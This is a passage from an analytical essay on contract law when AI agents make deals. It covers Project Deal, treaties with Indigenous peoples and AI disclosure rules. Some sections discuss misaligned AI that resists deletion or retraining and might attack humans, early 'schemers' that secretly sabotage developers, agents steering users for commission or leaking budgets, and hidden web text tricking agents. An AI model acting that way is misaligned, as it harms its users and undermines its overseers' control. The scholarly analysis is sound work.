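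However, this right covers only mistakes that a human makes. If the woman's own AI agent orders 1,000 by mistake, section 10 helps her only if she and the store had agreed on a security procedure that would have caught the error, and she followed it but the store did not. Otherwise she must rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which helps much less.

In July 2024, the UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a newer template for national laws, the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which takes effect only where a country enacts it. UNCITRAL's guide to the law (2025) describes automated systems as "tools with no independent will or legal personality". Unless the parties have agreed on another method, Article 7 attributes a system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. To identify that person, a court can consider who deployed the system, who controlled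 its settings and who benefited. That person cannot escape attribution merely because the result was unexpected.

Article 8, which countries may leave out, softens this. The other side cannot rely on an action if both of these are true:

- the person using the system could not reasonably have expected the action
- the other side knew, or should have known, that the person did not expect it

Imagine that a man asks his AI agent for two concert tickets and it buys 200. The seller should probably suspect an error, so Article 8 might release him. But if the agent buys two tickets for the wrong night, the seller has no reason to suspect anything and he has to pay. The parties can also agree that Article 8 will not apply, so a seller could try to exclude it in its standard terms. (These applications are inferences from the text.)

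In *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants* (2025), the European Law Institute, an independent non-profit that recommends legal reforms, announced proposed rules for consumers who use AI to make contracts. According to the institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025), Article 6 requires suppliers of these assistants to let consumers confirm or object to a contract, or opt out entirely. Article 22 limits how far an assistant's actions bind the consumer if the assistant departs from what one could reasonably expect.

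At the same event, the law professor Sophia Tang worried that this could be unfair to traders when an assistant behaves unpredictably. Her worry is reasonable, since the trader did not choose the assistant. But the consumer did not design it, and the supplier is usually in the best position to fix it. UNCITRAL's model law leaves any claim against the supplier to other law. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) have since drafted terms for deals between businesses in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, but the European Law Institute has not yet approved the terms.

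### When nobody knew about the mistake

In *Quoine v B2C2*, the Singapore bitcoin case, programs made contracts that the humans on one side would never have accepted. B2C2, a trading firm, had programmed its software to offer ether, a cryptocurrency, at about 10 bitcoin each whenever Quoine's exchange had few or no other orders. In April 2017, Quoine failed to make necessary changes to several systems. Its platform then closed other customers' positions and bought ether for them at the best available price, which was B2C2's and about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued.

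Fountain Court Chambers' *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) reports that B2C2 won, with a majority of four judges holding Quoine liable for reversing the trades. The Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) explained that a mistake makes a contract void at common law only if it concerns the contract's terms and the other side actually knew about it. The customers had wrongly assumed that the platform would work properly, which was a mistake about the circumstances rather than the terms. Statoil lost for a similar reason after its negotiator got the date of the ship's unloading wrong.

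The majority also considered what B2C2 knew. Because its program was deterministic, they looked at what the programmer knew, from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. They asked whether he had expected that only someone making a mistake would ever accept the offer, and had meant to exploit the mistake. They concluded that he had not.

Quoine wanted the court to imagine the traders meeting face to face, where the absurd price would have been obvious. The majority refused, because the traders had agreed to let their programs decide and had chosen "not to bargain for a right to review, confirm or invalidate" the results. Jonathan Mance dissented, and would have asked what a reasonable trader aware of the circumstances would have thought. His approach suits consumers better, since few people who hand their shopping to an AI agent mean to give up protection against obvious errors.

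The majority's test is hard to apply to modern AI agents, which can respond differently to the same message and whose developers do not choose each price. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* examines this problem in Singapore law. Suppose a buyer's AI agent misreads a price of $90 a month as $90 a year, and the seller's agent registers the error but closes the deal. If a human salesperson had noticed, the buyer could probably get out of the contract, because the mistake was about the price. But the contract stands if the court requires that a human knew of the mistake. It would be fairer to treat what the seller's agent registered as the seller's knowledge, but no court has yet decided this.

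### A market run by AI agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market the company tested in December 2025, in which AI agents represented both buyers and sellers. Sixty-nine employees in San Francisco let Anthropic's AI model, Claude, trade their unwanted belongings. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices and in what bargaining style. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals in ordinary language on Slack. No human could intervene or approve a deal.

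Anthropic ran four copies of this market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model. Participants did not know how the markets differed. One all-Opus market was real, and people exchanged the goods afterwards. Its agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000, from more than 500 listed items.

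| Outcome | Effect of having the stronger model |
|---|---|
| Deals per person | About 2 more |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 higher, which could be chance |
| Fairness of a deal, where 4 is neutral | 4.05, compared with 4.06 for the weaker model |

The average item cost about $20, so the effect on price was roughly 12 to 13%. Stronger agents selling to weaker ones got an average of $24.18, compared with $18.63 when both sides had the stronger model. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when the stronger model sold it and $38 when the weaker one did.

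People with the weaker model did not seem to notice that they had done worse. Twenty-eight participants had the stronger model in one of the mixed markets and the weaker model in the other, and Anthropic asked them to rank their results without telling them which was which. Seventeen preferred the stronger model's results and eleven preferred the weaker model's, a split that could easily occur by chance.

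Anthropic concludes that people with inferior agents might not realise they are losing out. But the participants may have cared more about which items they got than about paying an extra two or three dollars. The experiment is stronger evidence that an agent's quality affects the price it gets than that people would overlook a large loss.

It also had favorable conditions. The participants were colleagues who had volunteered, Anthropic supplied their budgets, and no company was trying to profit from them. Anthropic says real agents should not operate with so little human involvement. Even so, 46% of those it asked said they would pay for a similar service.

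### When the other side has a better agent

If a firm's AI agent is much better than the customer's, there is still a capability gap, but it is now between the agents. Careful instructions may not close it. In Anthropic's Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on whether its items sold or what it paid. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost entirely because they had asked for higher prices to begin with. This finding may not hold elsewhere, since Imas, Lee and Misra reported in 2025 that people's characteristics and the way they instructed their agents affected the results. If instructions do matter, people who write good ones would benefit and others would fall further behind.

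On the other hand, a customer's agent does not have to out-negotiate the seller's if it can find another seller. An average negotiator with ten offers may do better than a brilliant one with a single offer, provided it compares the offers properly. In a simulated marketplace described by Gagan Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft in 2025, every model tested strongly favoured the first offer it received. Replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage that offering better quality did.

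AI agents can also reveal their owner's bargaining position. Gilbert + Tobin describe a study in which agents shopping for a phone routinely revealed the user's private budget, despite instructions not to. An agent like that would have told the bicycle shop that the woman could pay $100, so the shop would not have needed to work it out. Newer models may have fewer of these weaknesses, but sellers' agents will improve too.

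### When the agent's provider earns from the seller

An AI agent can bargain well and still serve someone other than its user. Pasquale and Carter consider agents that accept or reject companies' privacy terms for consumers. They favor the idea because people rarely read such terms, but they expect firms that profit from personal data to release their own agents. Such an agent could play down the risks of a bad term, or collect data itself while claiming to need it to explain the terms. The firms could also push their agents up app store rankings, so that consumers rarely find better ones from non-profits.

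Suppose an agent books a $400 flight that pays the agent's provider a $30 commission, and never shows its owner an equally good flight for $340. Pasquale and Carter compare this kind of steering with search engines, which at first separated paid results clearly from the rest and later blurred the distinction. The risk is at least as great when an agent does the buying. In Salvi and colleagues' bookshop study, a biased assistant had a large effect even though customers made the final choice.

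Article 12 of the European Law Institute's rules addresses conflicts of interest. Pasquale and Carter doubt that disclosure will be enough, since people who use an agent to avoid reading may not read the disclosure either. They suggest that governments could license these agents, require them to be loyal to their users, or provide public agents.

Sellers may also try to influence an agent they don't control. An AI agent will probably ignore the colour of a "Buy now" button, but hidden text on a web page might trick it into ordering something. The institute has proposed banning businesses from designing their websites in ways that distort how a consumer's digital assistant works.

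Pasquale and Carter raise a further problem that even a perfectly loyal agent would not solve. A bank might offer each customer a small discount for letting its app track what they do in other apps. An agent could reasonably accept for its owner, who loses little. If millions of agents accept, the bank learns an enormous amount about its customers for very little money. They propose, as a starting point, that firms should pay people 66% of the value of their data. The figure is debatable, but they are right that many individually sensible agreements can produce a result that nobody agreed to.

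### When the agent misreads its owner

One Project Deal participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. It matched his taste but missed the more important fact that he did not need another. In the phone study, agents paid substantially more than the user's maximum about 10% of the time, and nearly 20% when the user set a mid-range budget.

Misunderstood preferences are harder to detect than a broken spending limit, because people leave so much unsaid. If Ms A told her own AI agent that she needed $40,000 and wanted no monthly payments, it might sell 30% of her house to the finance firm, which would meet both conditions. But she may have forgotten to mention that she wants her daughter to inherit the house, or assumed that the agent knew.

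She would probably be bound. The finance firm would have no reason to suspect a misunderstanding, so UNCITRAL's Article 8 would not help her. She would have a better chance under the European Law Institute's proposal if selling part of her home went beyond what she could reasonably have expected, but the firm would answer that she had asked for exactly this kind of money. Rules about unexpected actions work better against malfunctions than against plausible misreadings. (No court has decided a case like hers.)

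Using an agent may also weaken her other arguments against the deal. Undue influence would be hard to prove if she had never spoken to the firm's agent. If her own agent could understand every term, the firm might argue that there was no cognitive asymmetry under *Heller*. A court could reply that the agent's understanding is not hers, but then it would have to explain why she can rely on the agent to make contracts but not to understand them.

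### Would it help to approve each deal?

The simplest protection is for the agent to ask its owner before committing them to anything. That would have stopped the snowboard purchase. It would also protect Ms A if the agent asked, "Do you want to sell 30% of your house?"

Asking the owner to approve a deal works less well when she delegated because she could not judge it herself. A homeowner who approves a mortgage because her agent calls it the best available is still relying on the agent. And if the agent asks about every purchase, she will soon approve without looking, as people do with terms of service. It makes more sense for the agent to ask only about deals that are large, hard to reverse or different from anything the owner has approved before.

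Consumer law would also have to adjust. In the EU, most consumer protections apply shortly before or after a contract is made, when sellers have to give information and the buyer may have a right to withdraw. If an AI agent is buying, the owner may not be paying attention then. The owner makes the important decision earlier, when setting the budget and the permitted sellers, so some consumer lawyers want rules on how companies design the agents. Sellers could also be required to give agents machine-readable information in much more detail than people could use. More disclosure usually overwhelms people, but an agent with accurate information about its owner's priorities could pick out the few facts that matter.

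### Choosing an agent one cannot judge

Delegation may seem only to move the original problem back a step. The homeowner uses an AI agent because she cannot evaluate the mortgage, and for the same reason she cannot evaluate whether the agent has chosen well. If she asks another AI agent to check, she has to decide whether to trust that one.

But people accept this uncertainty whenever they hire a lawyer or a broker. Most clients could not spot a badly drafted clause, so they rely on the lawyer's licence and reputation, and on being able to sue if something goes wrong. A client's consent to a settlement still seems meaningful even if she could not have negotiated it herself. Pasquale and Carter note that people regularly hire experts when they buy a home, but would not pay one to look at a website's privacy terms. AI agents could make such help affordable for small contracts too.

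Clients can trust lawyers largely because of the institutions around them, which limits the comparison with AI agents. A lawyer has to pass exams, avoid conflicts of interest and answer to a professional body that can end their career. Brokers often have weaker duties, which can lead them to sell inferior products for commission, as some Indian insurance agents and American brokers did. No comparable profession oversees most AI agents, and Pasquale and Carter say the law on claims against AI developers is still developing slowly. An AI agent's mistakes may also spread further than a careless lawyer's, since a flaw in a popular model could affect millions of people on the same day.

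AI agents are in one way easier to judge than lawyers, because a testing organisation could make an agent negotiate the same house sale a thousand times, which nobody can do with a lawyer, and publish how often it overspends or reveals its owner's limit. The Project Deal participants could not tell that one model was worse, but Anthropic could, because it had compared the two models on the same goods. A customer who knows an agent's test results does not need to understand how it bargains, just as she can trust a car's crash rating without being an engineer. The tests would have to be independent, and the agent would have to behave in real deals as it does in tests.

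The owner can also set limits on the agent so that she has to trust it less. Anyone can understand "Spend no more than $900" or "Never put my house at risk", and software outside the agent's control could enforce a spending cap. But some limits require knowledge the owner lacks. Ms A could tell her agent not to sell any of the house, because that depends on what she wants for her daughter, but she could not easily tell it to sell no more than 16%, because choosing that figure requires knowing what return is reasonable and how long she is likely to stay.

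## Agreements with an AI as a party, and agreements that bind a whole people

The finance firm owns the 30% of Ms A's house that its AI agent bought, so if a court cancels the deal, the firm has to give the share back. Some scholars want AI systems to own property and make contracts for themselves. If the law allowed this, the agent could keep the share, or sell it and spend the money on computing power, and Ms A would have to sue the agent.

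The most developed argument for letting AI systems be parties to agreements is about human safety. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that catastrophic conflict between people and AI systems would be less likely if those systems could make contracts, own property and sue. They have in mind systems that are roughly as capable as people, can plan strategically and are at least partly misaligned, meaning they pursue goals humans do not want.

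### Why each side would attack

Under present law, a company can delete or retrain its AI system whenever it likes. If the system's goals overlap with the company's by only 40%, the company will want to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80%. The system can't reach its goals once it is deleted or retrained, so it has a reason to resist. It also has a reason to disable people in general, since governments would take the company's side.

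Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which each side either attacks the other or ignores it. An attack is an attempt to disempower the other side for good. The numbers are only illustrative:

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI ignores** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The two sides face a prisoner's dilemma. If one side is peaceful, the other gets a payoff of 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring it. If one side attacks, the other gets 1,000 by fighting back and 0 by doing nothing. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if both stayed peaceful.

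Threatening the AI with punishment does not help, because it already expects humans to delete it. A legal right not to be deleted might help, but only if humans can leave the AI more than the 1,000 it could get by fighting and still keep more than the 3,000 they could get by leaving it alone. This is possible with 5,000 units to divide, but not with 3,999. Humans would also give something up by respecting this right, so the AI may doubt that they will respect it for long.

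A peace agreement would not work either. If the AI broke it by destroying humanity, there would be no court left to enforce it.

Salib and Goldstein's solution is a long series of small contracts that courts can enforce. The AI might sell a vaccine formula for some computing time, then sell another. If each trade is worth 3 units to each side, both will have 5,001 after 1,667 trades, which is more than either could get from a surprise attack. The AI also needs property rights, so that nobody can take its earnings, and the right to sue anyone who damages it. If the two sides knew in advance which trade would be the last, the incentive to cooperate would unravel.

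Even with these contracts, attacking is rational for each side if it expects the other to attack. Salib and Goldstein think that the larger gains from trade make peace more likely, and that granting the rights early would help convince AI systems of humans' intentions.

Salib and Goldstein leave out that people usually value later gains less than earlier ones, and say that including this would generally just mean more trades are needed. But more trades are not always enough. If each trade were worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series would add up to only 3,000 units. The argument therefore needs a great many trades in a fairly short time, and Salib and Goldstein do expect billions of trades.

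### What if people misjudge the trades?

In the game, every trade benefits both sides. This is usually a fair assumption about voluntary exchange, because people give up things they value less than what they get, but it requires that they can tell what they are getting.

An uneven split would not matter much. If each trade gave the AI 5 units and humans 1, humans would need just over 5,000 trades instead of 1,667, and peace would still be worth more to them than attacking. But suppose that the AI is so persuasive that humans lose 1 unit on an average trade without realising it. They might stay peaceful, because they think they are doing well, while the AI gradually acquires most of what they own. Salib and Goldstein's argument would have prevented a war without protecting the people it was meant to protect. (This extension of the game is an inference.)

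Salib and Goldstein would let the law punish an AI for fraud, and note that fines can deter it only once it has something to lose. Such punishment would help with outright lies, but less with the lukewarm descriptions of rival products that worked so well in Salvi and colleagues' bookshop study.

People would also need to know whom they were dealing with. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes that AI systems should own the computers they run on and their weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how a model behaves. These property rights would be as inalienable as a person's right to bodily integrity. The proposal leaves open how to count AI agents that can copy themselves. Suppose an agent takes $20,000 to design a house extension, makes a thousand copies of itself and never delivers the plans. The homeowner would have to work out which copy owes her the money. If the agent's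 only assets were weights and computers that creditors couldn't seize, she might collect nothing even if she won her case.

### Paying an AI to reveal its aims

A developer could make a deal with an AI system before any law gave it rights. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers AI systems that secretly work against their developers but are too weak to have a real chance of taking power. Such a system should expect a more capable successor to replace it. Because that successor may not share its goals, the system might accept a deal.

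The developer would give money to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests, since the AI cannot enforce a contract itself. In return, the AI would demonstrate how it is misaligned, stop sabotaging safety research and report any security holes it knows about. The trustees would probably invest most of the money until people had better tools for checking whether the AI had kept its promises.

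In some ways, the AI is the weaker party. According to *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs*, a LessWrong post, developers can plant false beliefs in an AI through training, so it may be unable to tell whether an offer is real. Redwood Research adds that the AI will by default forget the negotiation, while the humans remember whatever it revealed. Few people would say a person had consented to a contract if the other party could rewrite her memories.

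The humans, for their part, may not know what the AI's help is worth. A reader of Redwood Research's blog pointed out that the AI could exaggerate the danger from its successor to get better terms. The developer would then be getting protection from the only party that had assessed the danger.

*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* is most optimistic about buying things that humans can check immediately, such as evidence that the AI is misaligned. A promise not to seize power is much harder to verify. Favoring purchases that can be checked also makes sense as a way to protect consent, because a developer that can test what it bought doesn't need to be as clever as the AI selling it.

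Another way to limit the damage is to keep the payments small. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* suggests trying to make AI systems prefer modest, certain rewards to risky attempts at gaining power. Humans could then offer sums small enough that the AI would have little reason to doubt it would be paid, and the money would not help it much if it later tried to take over. Humans would also lose little by overpaying.

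Redwood Research says that a powerful, more ambitious AI system might accept nothing less than a substantial share of control over the future. A company cannot give that away. One commenter on the LessWrong post objected that individual technology companies have no political or moral authority to negotiate for their government or for humanity. The post's author agreed, and would be happy for governments that took the risk seriously to take over the negotiations.

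But governments may not be able to wait until they understand exactly what they are giving up. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) points out that some deals benefit both sides only while neither knows how things will turn out. For example, two countries that might each win a race to build advanced AI could agree that the winner will give the loser a fifth of the gains. Both might sign today, but the winner would have no reason to sign afterwards. Insurance works the same way. This is an exception to the idea that more information always improves consent, but it depends on both sides being uncertain. If one country's AI can already predict the winner, that country is taking advantage of the other's ignorance rather than buying insurance.

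### Losing control through good trades

Suppose humans own 100 units of wealth and AI systems own 10, and trade between them increases human wealth by 2% a year and AI wealth by 30%. After ten years, humans have about 122 units and the AIs have about 138. Humans have become richer every year and may never have made a deal they regretted, but they now own less than half of the total.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a broader version of this problem. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need human work and cooperation. As AI replaces both, people could lose their influence even if no AI attacks them. Good contracts do not prevent this, because a contract protects what each side gets from a trade, not their relative power afterwards.

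Salib and Goldstein accept that giving AIs rights would increase the risk if those rights let a moderately powerful AI become so powerful that it no longer feared conflict or gained anything from trade. They offer several replies to this concern.

First, trade may remain worthwhile for a long time, even if AI is better than humans at everything. Salib and Goldstein imagine a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. An accountant takes an hour and charges $300. The lawyer still hires the accountant, because doing it herself would cost her $500 in lost earnings. Similarly, an AI that is short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers and use the chips for something more valuable. But this works only if people don't also need whatever the AI is short of. If it is short of energy, Salib and Goldstein acknowledge, it would do better to take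 the power stations and "let humans starve in the dark."

They would also give AI systems duties along with rights. The law could forbid AI systems to improve themselves without human oversight, or to invest in weapons and political influence. Penalties would depend on how much a violation helped the AI gain power, even if the violation had not yet harmed anyone. Humans could also invest in defences that keep an attack difficult.

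Kolt is less confident about such penalties. People may be unable to disable an AI more capable than they are, and AI systems may not respond to threats as humans and companies do. Kolt also worries that AI agents will help to write and enforce the law. An agent that trades cryptocurrency, for example, could draft lenient rules for such trading. If that happened, the duties Salib and Goldstein rely on could weaken along with human control.

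Salib and Goldstein's final reply is that, without rights, moderately powerful AI systems would almost certainly attack anyway, so in the worst case rights only delay the conflict. This depends heavily on the original game. If developers could control such systems reliably, or train most of them to have acceptable goals, conflict would be much less likely, and giving the systems rights might create a new danger. Until we know how likely conflict is without rights, it therefore seems unwise to grant rights that would be hard to take back. Salib and Goldstein disagree and favour granting rights too early over granting them too late, because they expect people would override the rights if AI systems did something terrible.

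### When the weaker side is a people

A person who signs a bad contract mostly harms herself, but a leader who signs a bad treaty also binds people who opposed it and children who had no say. The closest legal history is that of Indigenous peoples who made agreements with colonial powers. They were just as able as the people they dealt with, but they faced more soldiers and often could not read the documents. The comparisons with AI below are inferences from that history.

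In the early United States, settlers, speculators and state governments often bought tribal land through fraud, or from individuals who had no right to sell it. The resulting disputes threatened to start wars. Congress responded in 1790 with the first of the Nonintercourse Acts, which made any purchase of tribal land void unless it was made at a public treaty held under federal authority. President Washington told Seneca leaders that the federal government would "never consent to your being defrauded".

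Some buyers ignored the law. In 1795 New York State bought about 100,000 acres from the Oneida without federal approval. The law made such sales void, and they did not become valid just because nobody challenged them for years. In 1985 the US Supreme Court allowed the Oneida to claim damages. In Maine, the Passamaquoddy and Penobscot used the same law to claim more than half of the state, and in 1980 they settled for $81.5 million. Later courts were less favorable to such claims. In 2005 a federal appeals court threw out an award of nearly $248 million to the Cayuga, largely because it considered reopening such old sales too disruptive.

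So the rule worked best at getting tribes some compensation, generations later, from buyers who had bypassed the government. It did much less to protect tribes from the government itself, which had become the only lawful buyer and could offer low prices. In 1835 federal officials signed the Treaty of New Echota with a small group of Cherokee who had no authority from their nation's government. The treaty gave up all remaining Cherokee land in the East. Thousands of Cherokee protested, but the Senate approved the treaty, and thousands died when the army forced them west.

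An 1868 treaty between the United States and the Sioux required three-quarters of the adult Sioux men to approve any sale of their reservation. In 1876 Congress cut off their food rations until they gave up the Black Hills. Only about 10% of the men signed, and Congress took the land anyway. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of $17.1 million plus interest, but the Sioux have refused the money because they want the land.

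A government that approved its citizens' deals with AI systems could have a similar conflict of interest. If it taxed an AI's profits or relied on that AI for defence, it would have reasons to approve deals that were bad for its people. A company that offered an AI a share of the future on humanity's behalf would lack the authority to do so, as did the Cherokee who signed the Treaty of New Echota on their nation's behalf.

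### Reading a treaty as the weaker side understood it

US officials usually wrote the treaties in English and chose the interpreters. Judges eventually responded by reading ambiguous terms in the tribe's favour. In *Jones v. Meehan* (1899), the Supreme Court said courts should read a treaty's words "in the sense in which they would naturally be understood by the Indians".

This rule has had large practical effects. In the 1850s, tribes in what is now Washington State gave up most of their land but kept the right to fish "in common with" the settlers. The negotiators used Chinook Jargon, a trading language with a small vocabulary. The state later argued that the phrase gave tribal members only the same chance to fish as anyone else. In 1979 the Supreme Court disagreed and held that the tribes were entitled to up to half of the fish that could safely be caught. By then, the tribes had been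 losing most of that catch for decades.

The rule could work well against an AI that drafts its own agreements, because the AI would no longer benefit from vague wording. It extends to a whole people the approach an English court took in *Curtis*, the case of the stained wedding dress. But the rule doesn't help when a harmful term is clear, and it depends on a court that the stronger side respects. In *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903), the Supreme Court held that Congress could break a treaty with the Kiowa and Comanche even though the tribes had not given the consent the treaty required.

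### Two texts of one treaty

The Treaty of Waitangi, which British officials and Māori chiefs first signed in New Zealand in February 1840, shows what can happen when each side agrees to a different text. In the English version, the chiefs gave the Crown "sovereignty" and kept possession of their lands, forests and fisheries. The missionary Henry Williams and his son translated it into Māori overnight. In their translation, the chiefs gave up *kāwanatanga*, roughly "governorship", and kept *tino rangatiratanga*, their full authority as chiefs. About 500 chiefs signed the Māori text, and only about 40 signed the English one.

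Both versions gave the Crown the first right to buy Māori land. Officials presented this as protection from dishonest private buyers, but it also meant that Māori could not look for a better offer. In 1848 the Crown bought more than 13 million acres from Ngāi Tahu, a South Island tribe, for £2,000. The tribe kept about 6,400 acres of that land, far less than it believed the Crown had promised.

For more than a century, the treaty gave Māori little help in court. In 1877 one judge called it "a simple nullity". In 1975 Parliament set up the Waitangi Tribunal to investigate breaches and required it to consider both texts. Ngāi Tahu reached a settlement worth NZ$170 million in 1998, a small fraction of what it had lost. In 2014 the Tribunal concluded that the chiefs who signed in February 1840 had not given up their sovereignty. Most of the Tribunal's recommendations are not binding, and the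 government replied that the Crown is sovereign regardless.

An agreement between a country and an AI could also have two texts, a summary that citizens vote on and a full version that only the AI can follow. As with the homeowner's mortgage, the law could hold the AI to its summary. But Māori speakers who knew English could compare the two versions of the treaty, whereas citizens might discover a difference between the summary and the full version only when the AI acted on it.

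### Free, prior and informed consent

In the twentieth century, governments often approved mines and dams on Indigenous land before consulting the people who lived there. In response, the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007) set a standard that consent should be free from pressure, come before the project starts and rest on adequate information. The people concerned also give consent through their own representatives, so a government or company should not be able to pick the representatives most likely to agree.

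This standard can help communities stop projects they oppose. In 2013 India's Supreme Court, applying a law based on similar principles, told the government to let village councils in the Niyamgiri hills consider how a planned bauxite mine would affect their rights. All twelve councils rejected the mine, and the government refused permission for it.

However, the UN Declaration is not itself a binding treaty, and governments disagree about whether it lets a community veto a project. Companies can also follow a consent procedure without getting the community's real consent. Philippine law has required free and prior informed consent since 1997, but leaders of the Subanon people complained that a mining company had obtained it from a council of elders that their customs did not recognise.

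If a country were considering an agreement with AI systems, the most useful requirement might be prior consent, with a vote held while citizens could still refuse. Once hospitals and power companies depend on an AI, citizens cannot realistically vote to do without it. Informed consent would be harder to get, and an AI that helped explain the proposal to millions of voters could influence all of them at once.

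### Fraud and force between states

For most of modern history, a treaty that a country signed at gunpoint was valid. Otherwise a defeated country could have ignored any peace treaty. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) changed this, and its rules resemble the contract-law rules on misrepresentation and duress:

| Article | What went wrong | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 49 | Another negotiating state's fraud led the state to agree | The state may withdraw its consent |
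| 50 | Another negotiating state bribed its representative | The state may withdraw its consent |
| 51 | Someone coerced its representative personally | Its consent has no legal effect |
| 52 | Someone used or threatened unlawful force against the state | The treaty is void |

The drafters had a recent example of coercion in mind. In March 1939, the Czechoslovak president, Emil Hácha, signed a document placing his country under German protection after German leaders threatened to bomb Prague.

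States have rarely used these rules. A treaty's victim may be too weak to object, and the stronger party can usually apply pressure without soldiers. At the conference that adopted the Convention, a group of mostly Asian, African and Latin American states proposed that "force" should include economic and political pressure. Western governments opposed this, and the conference instead condemned such pressure in a separate declaration. The Convention also covers only treaties made between states after it came into force, so it does not help the Sioux or Ngāi Tahu.

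The Convention would not apply to an agreement between a state and an AI system, because an AI system is not a state. If a future treaty copied these rules, they would cover an AI that lied to a country or threatened its power supply, but not one that was just much better at negotiating, because the Convention has no equivalent to the doctrine of undue influence. Its drafters could assume that a government has advisers and can look after itself. That assumption would be much weaker if the advisers were also AI systems, or if the other side could out-argue all of them.

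### Where the comparison fails

By 1828 the Cherokee had a written constitution and a newspaper in two languages. They understood what the United States wanted, and in 1832 the Supreme Court held that Georgia's laws had no force on their land, but they still lost it. Better explanations would not have saved them, because their problem was unequal power.

People dealing with a much more capable AI might have the opposite problem. They could have an army, honest courts and as much time as they wanted, and still be unable to work out how an agreement would affect them in thirty years. A good translator could have told the Māori chiefs what "sovereignty" meant, but there may be no way to explain a plan that no human can follow.

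The comparison can also be unfair to the peoples involved. Colonial governments often claimed that Indigenous people could not manage their own affairs, and used this to justify taking control of their land and money. In 1831 Chief Justice Marshall compared the tribes' relationship with the United States to that of "a ward to his guardian", and the United States then took much of the tribes' property. Anyone who argues that humanity needs a guardian because AI is so much more capable should have to explain why the new guardian would behave better, particularly if it is also an AI.

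## Safeguards that help the person decide: disclosure, time and independent advice

The law more often leaves a decision with the weaker party than with a guardian, and it tries to help her decide well by giving her facts, time or an adviser. Legislators and judges designed these safeguards for inequalities between humans, and even there their record is mixed.

### Saying that it is an AI, and whom it serves

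Disclosure corrects a false belief or supplies a missing one. Someone who thinks a patient employee is helping him may accept advice that he would check if he knew it came from software. In guidelines published in July, the European Commission (2026) explains that people who know they are dealing with an AI can avoid relying on it too much and adjust how far they trust it.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act has required companies that provide AI systems to design them so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The notice must come at the start of the first interaction, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

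Under the guidelines, an AI agent that negotiates or concludes contracts must also disclose whom it represents. Conventus Law points out that the Act never uses the word "agent", and Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the guidelines are not binding. The guidelines also exclude messages that AI drafts and humans send. If an insurer's staff properly review an AI-written settlement offer before sending it, the insurer need not tell the policyholder about the AI.

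In the United States, the general ban on deceptive trade practices often requires disclosure when a customer would not expect a chatbot and its presence could affect their choice, according to DLA Piper's *AI disclosure laws on commercial chatbot interactions are on the rise* (2026). Some states have added their own rules, which differ a good deal:

| State | When a business must reveal the AI |
|---|---|
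| Maine | Whenever a reasonable consumer might otherwise think it is human |
| New Jersey | At the start, when selling or advertising merchandise or real estate |
| Utah | When the customer clearly asks, or from the start in some high-risk dealings with regulated professions |
| California | Only if the business means to mislead people about the bot's identity, to deceive them about the content and make a sale |

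A California customer would have to prove two kinds of bad intent, while the Maine Legislature's *Required disclosure of use of artificial intelligence chatbot* (2025) requires no proof of bad intent. No rule in the table requires the agent to disclose whom it works for.

These rules may not last. Colorado repealed its broader AI law in May 2026, and the narrower replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). A draft US Senate bill would override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

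Ms A always knew she was talking with an AI, so telling her so would have changed nothing. It would have helped her more to hear on the first day, before she came to trust the agent, that it worked for a company that sells home finance.

### What disclosure has achieved

Ben-Shahar and Schneider, the best-known critics of mandatory disclosure, argue that it depends on too many things going right. Legislators must choose the right facts, firms must present them clearly, and customers must read, understand and use them. They also point out that a single disclosure can be too long to absorb, and that many short ones can add up to more than anyone can attend to. The second problem is especially likely with AI notices, because a person who deals with thirty AI agents a week will soon stop noticing each one's opening statement that it is an AI.

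Their conclusion is too sweeping for disclosures that have been tested first. In 2007 James Lacko and Janis Pappalardo of the US Federal Trade Commission compared the mortgage forms then in use with a prototype they had designed around what borrowers needed to know. People answered 61% of questions about the loan correctly with the old forms and 80% with the prototype. In a 2011 study by Marianne Bertrand and Adair Morse, some payday borrowers saw how the fees would add up in dollars over three months if they kept renewing the loan. This reduced their payday borrowing by about 11% over the next four months, which is a modest effect, but they were real borrowers who needed cash.

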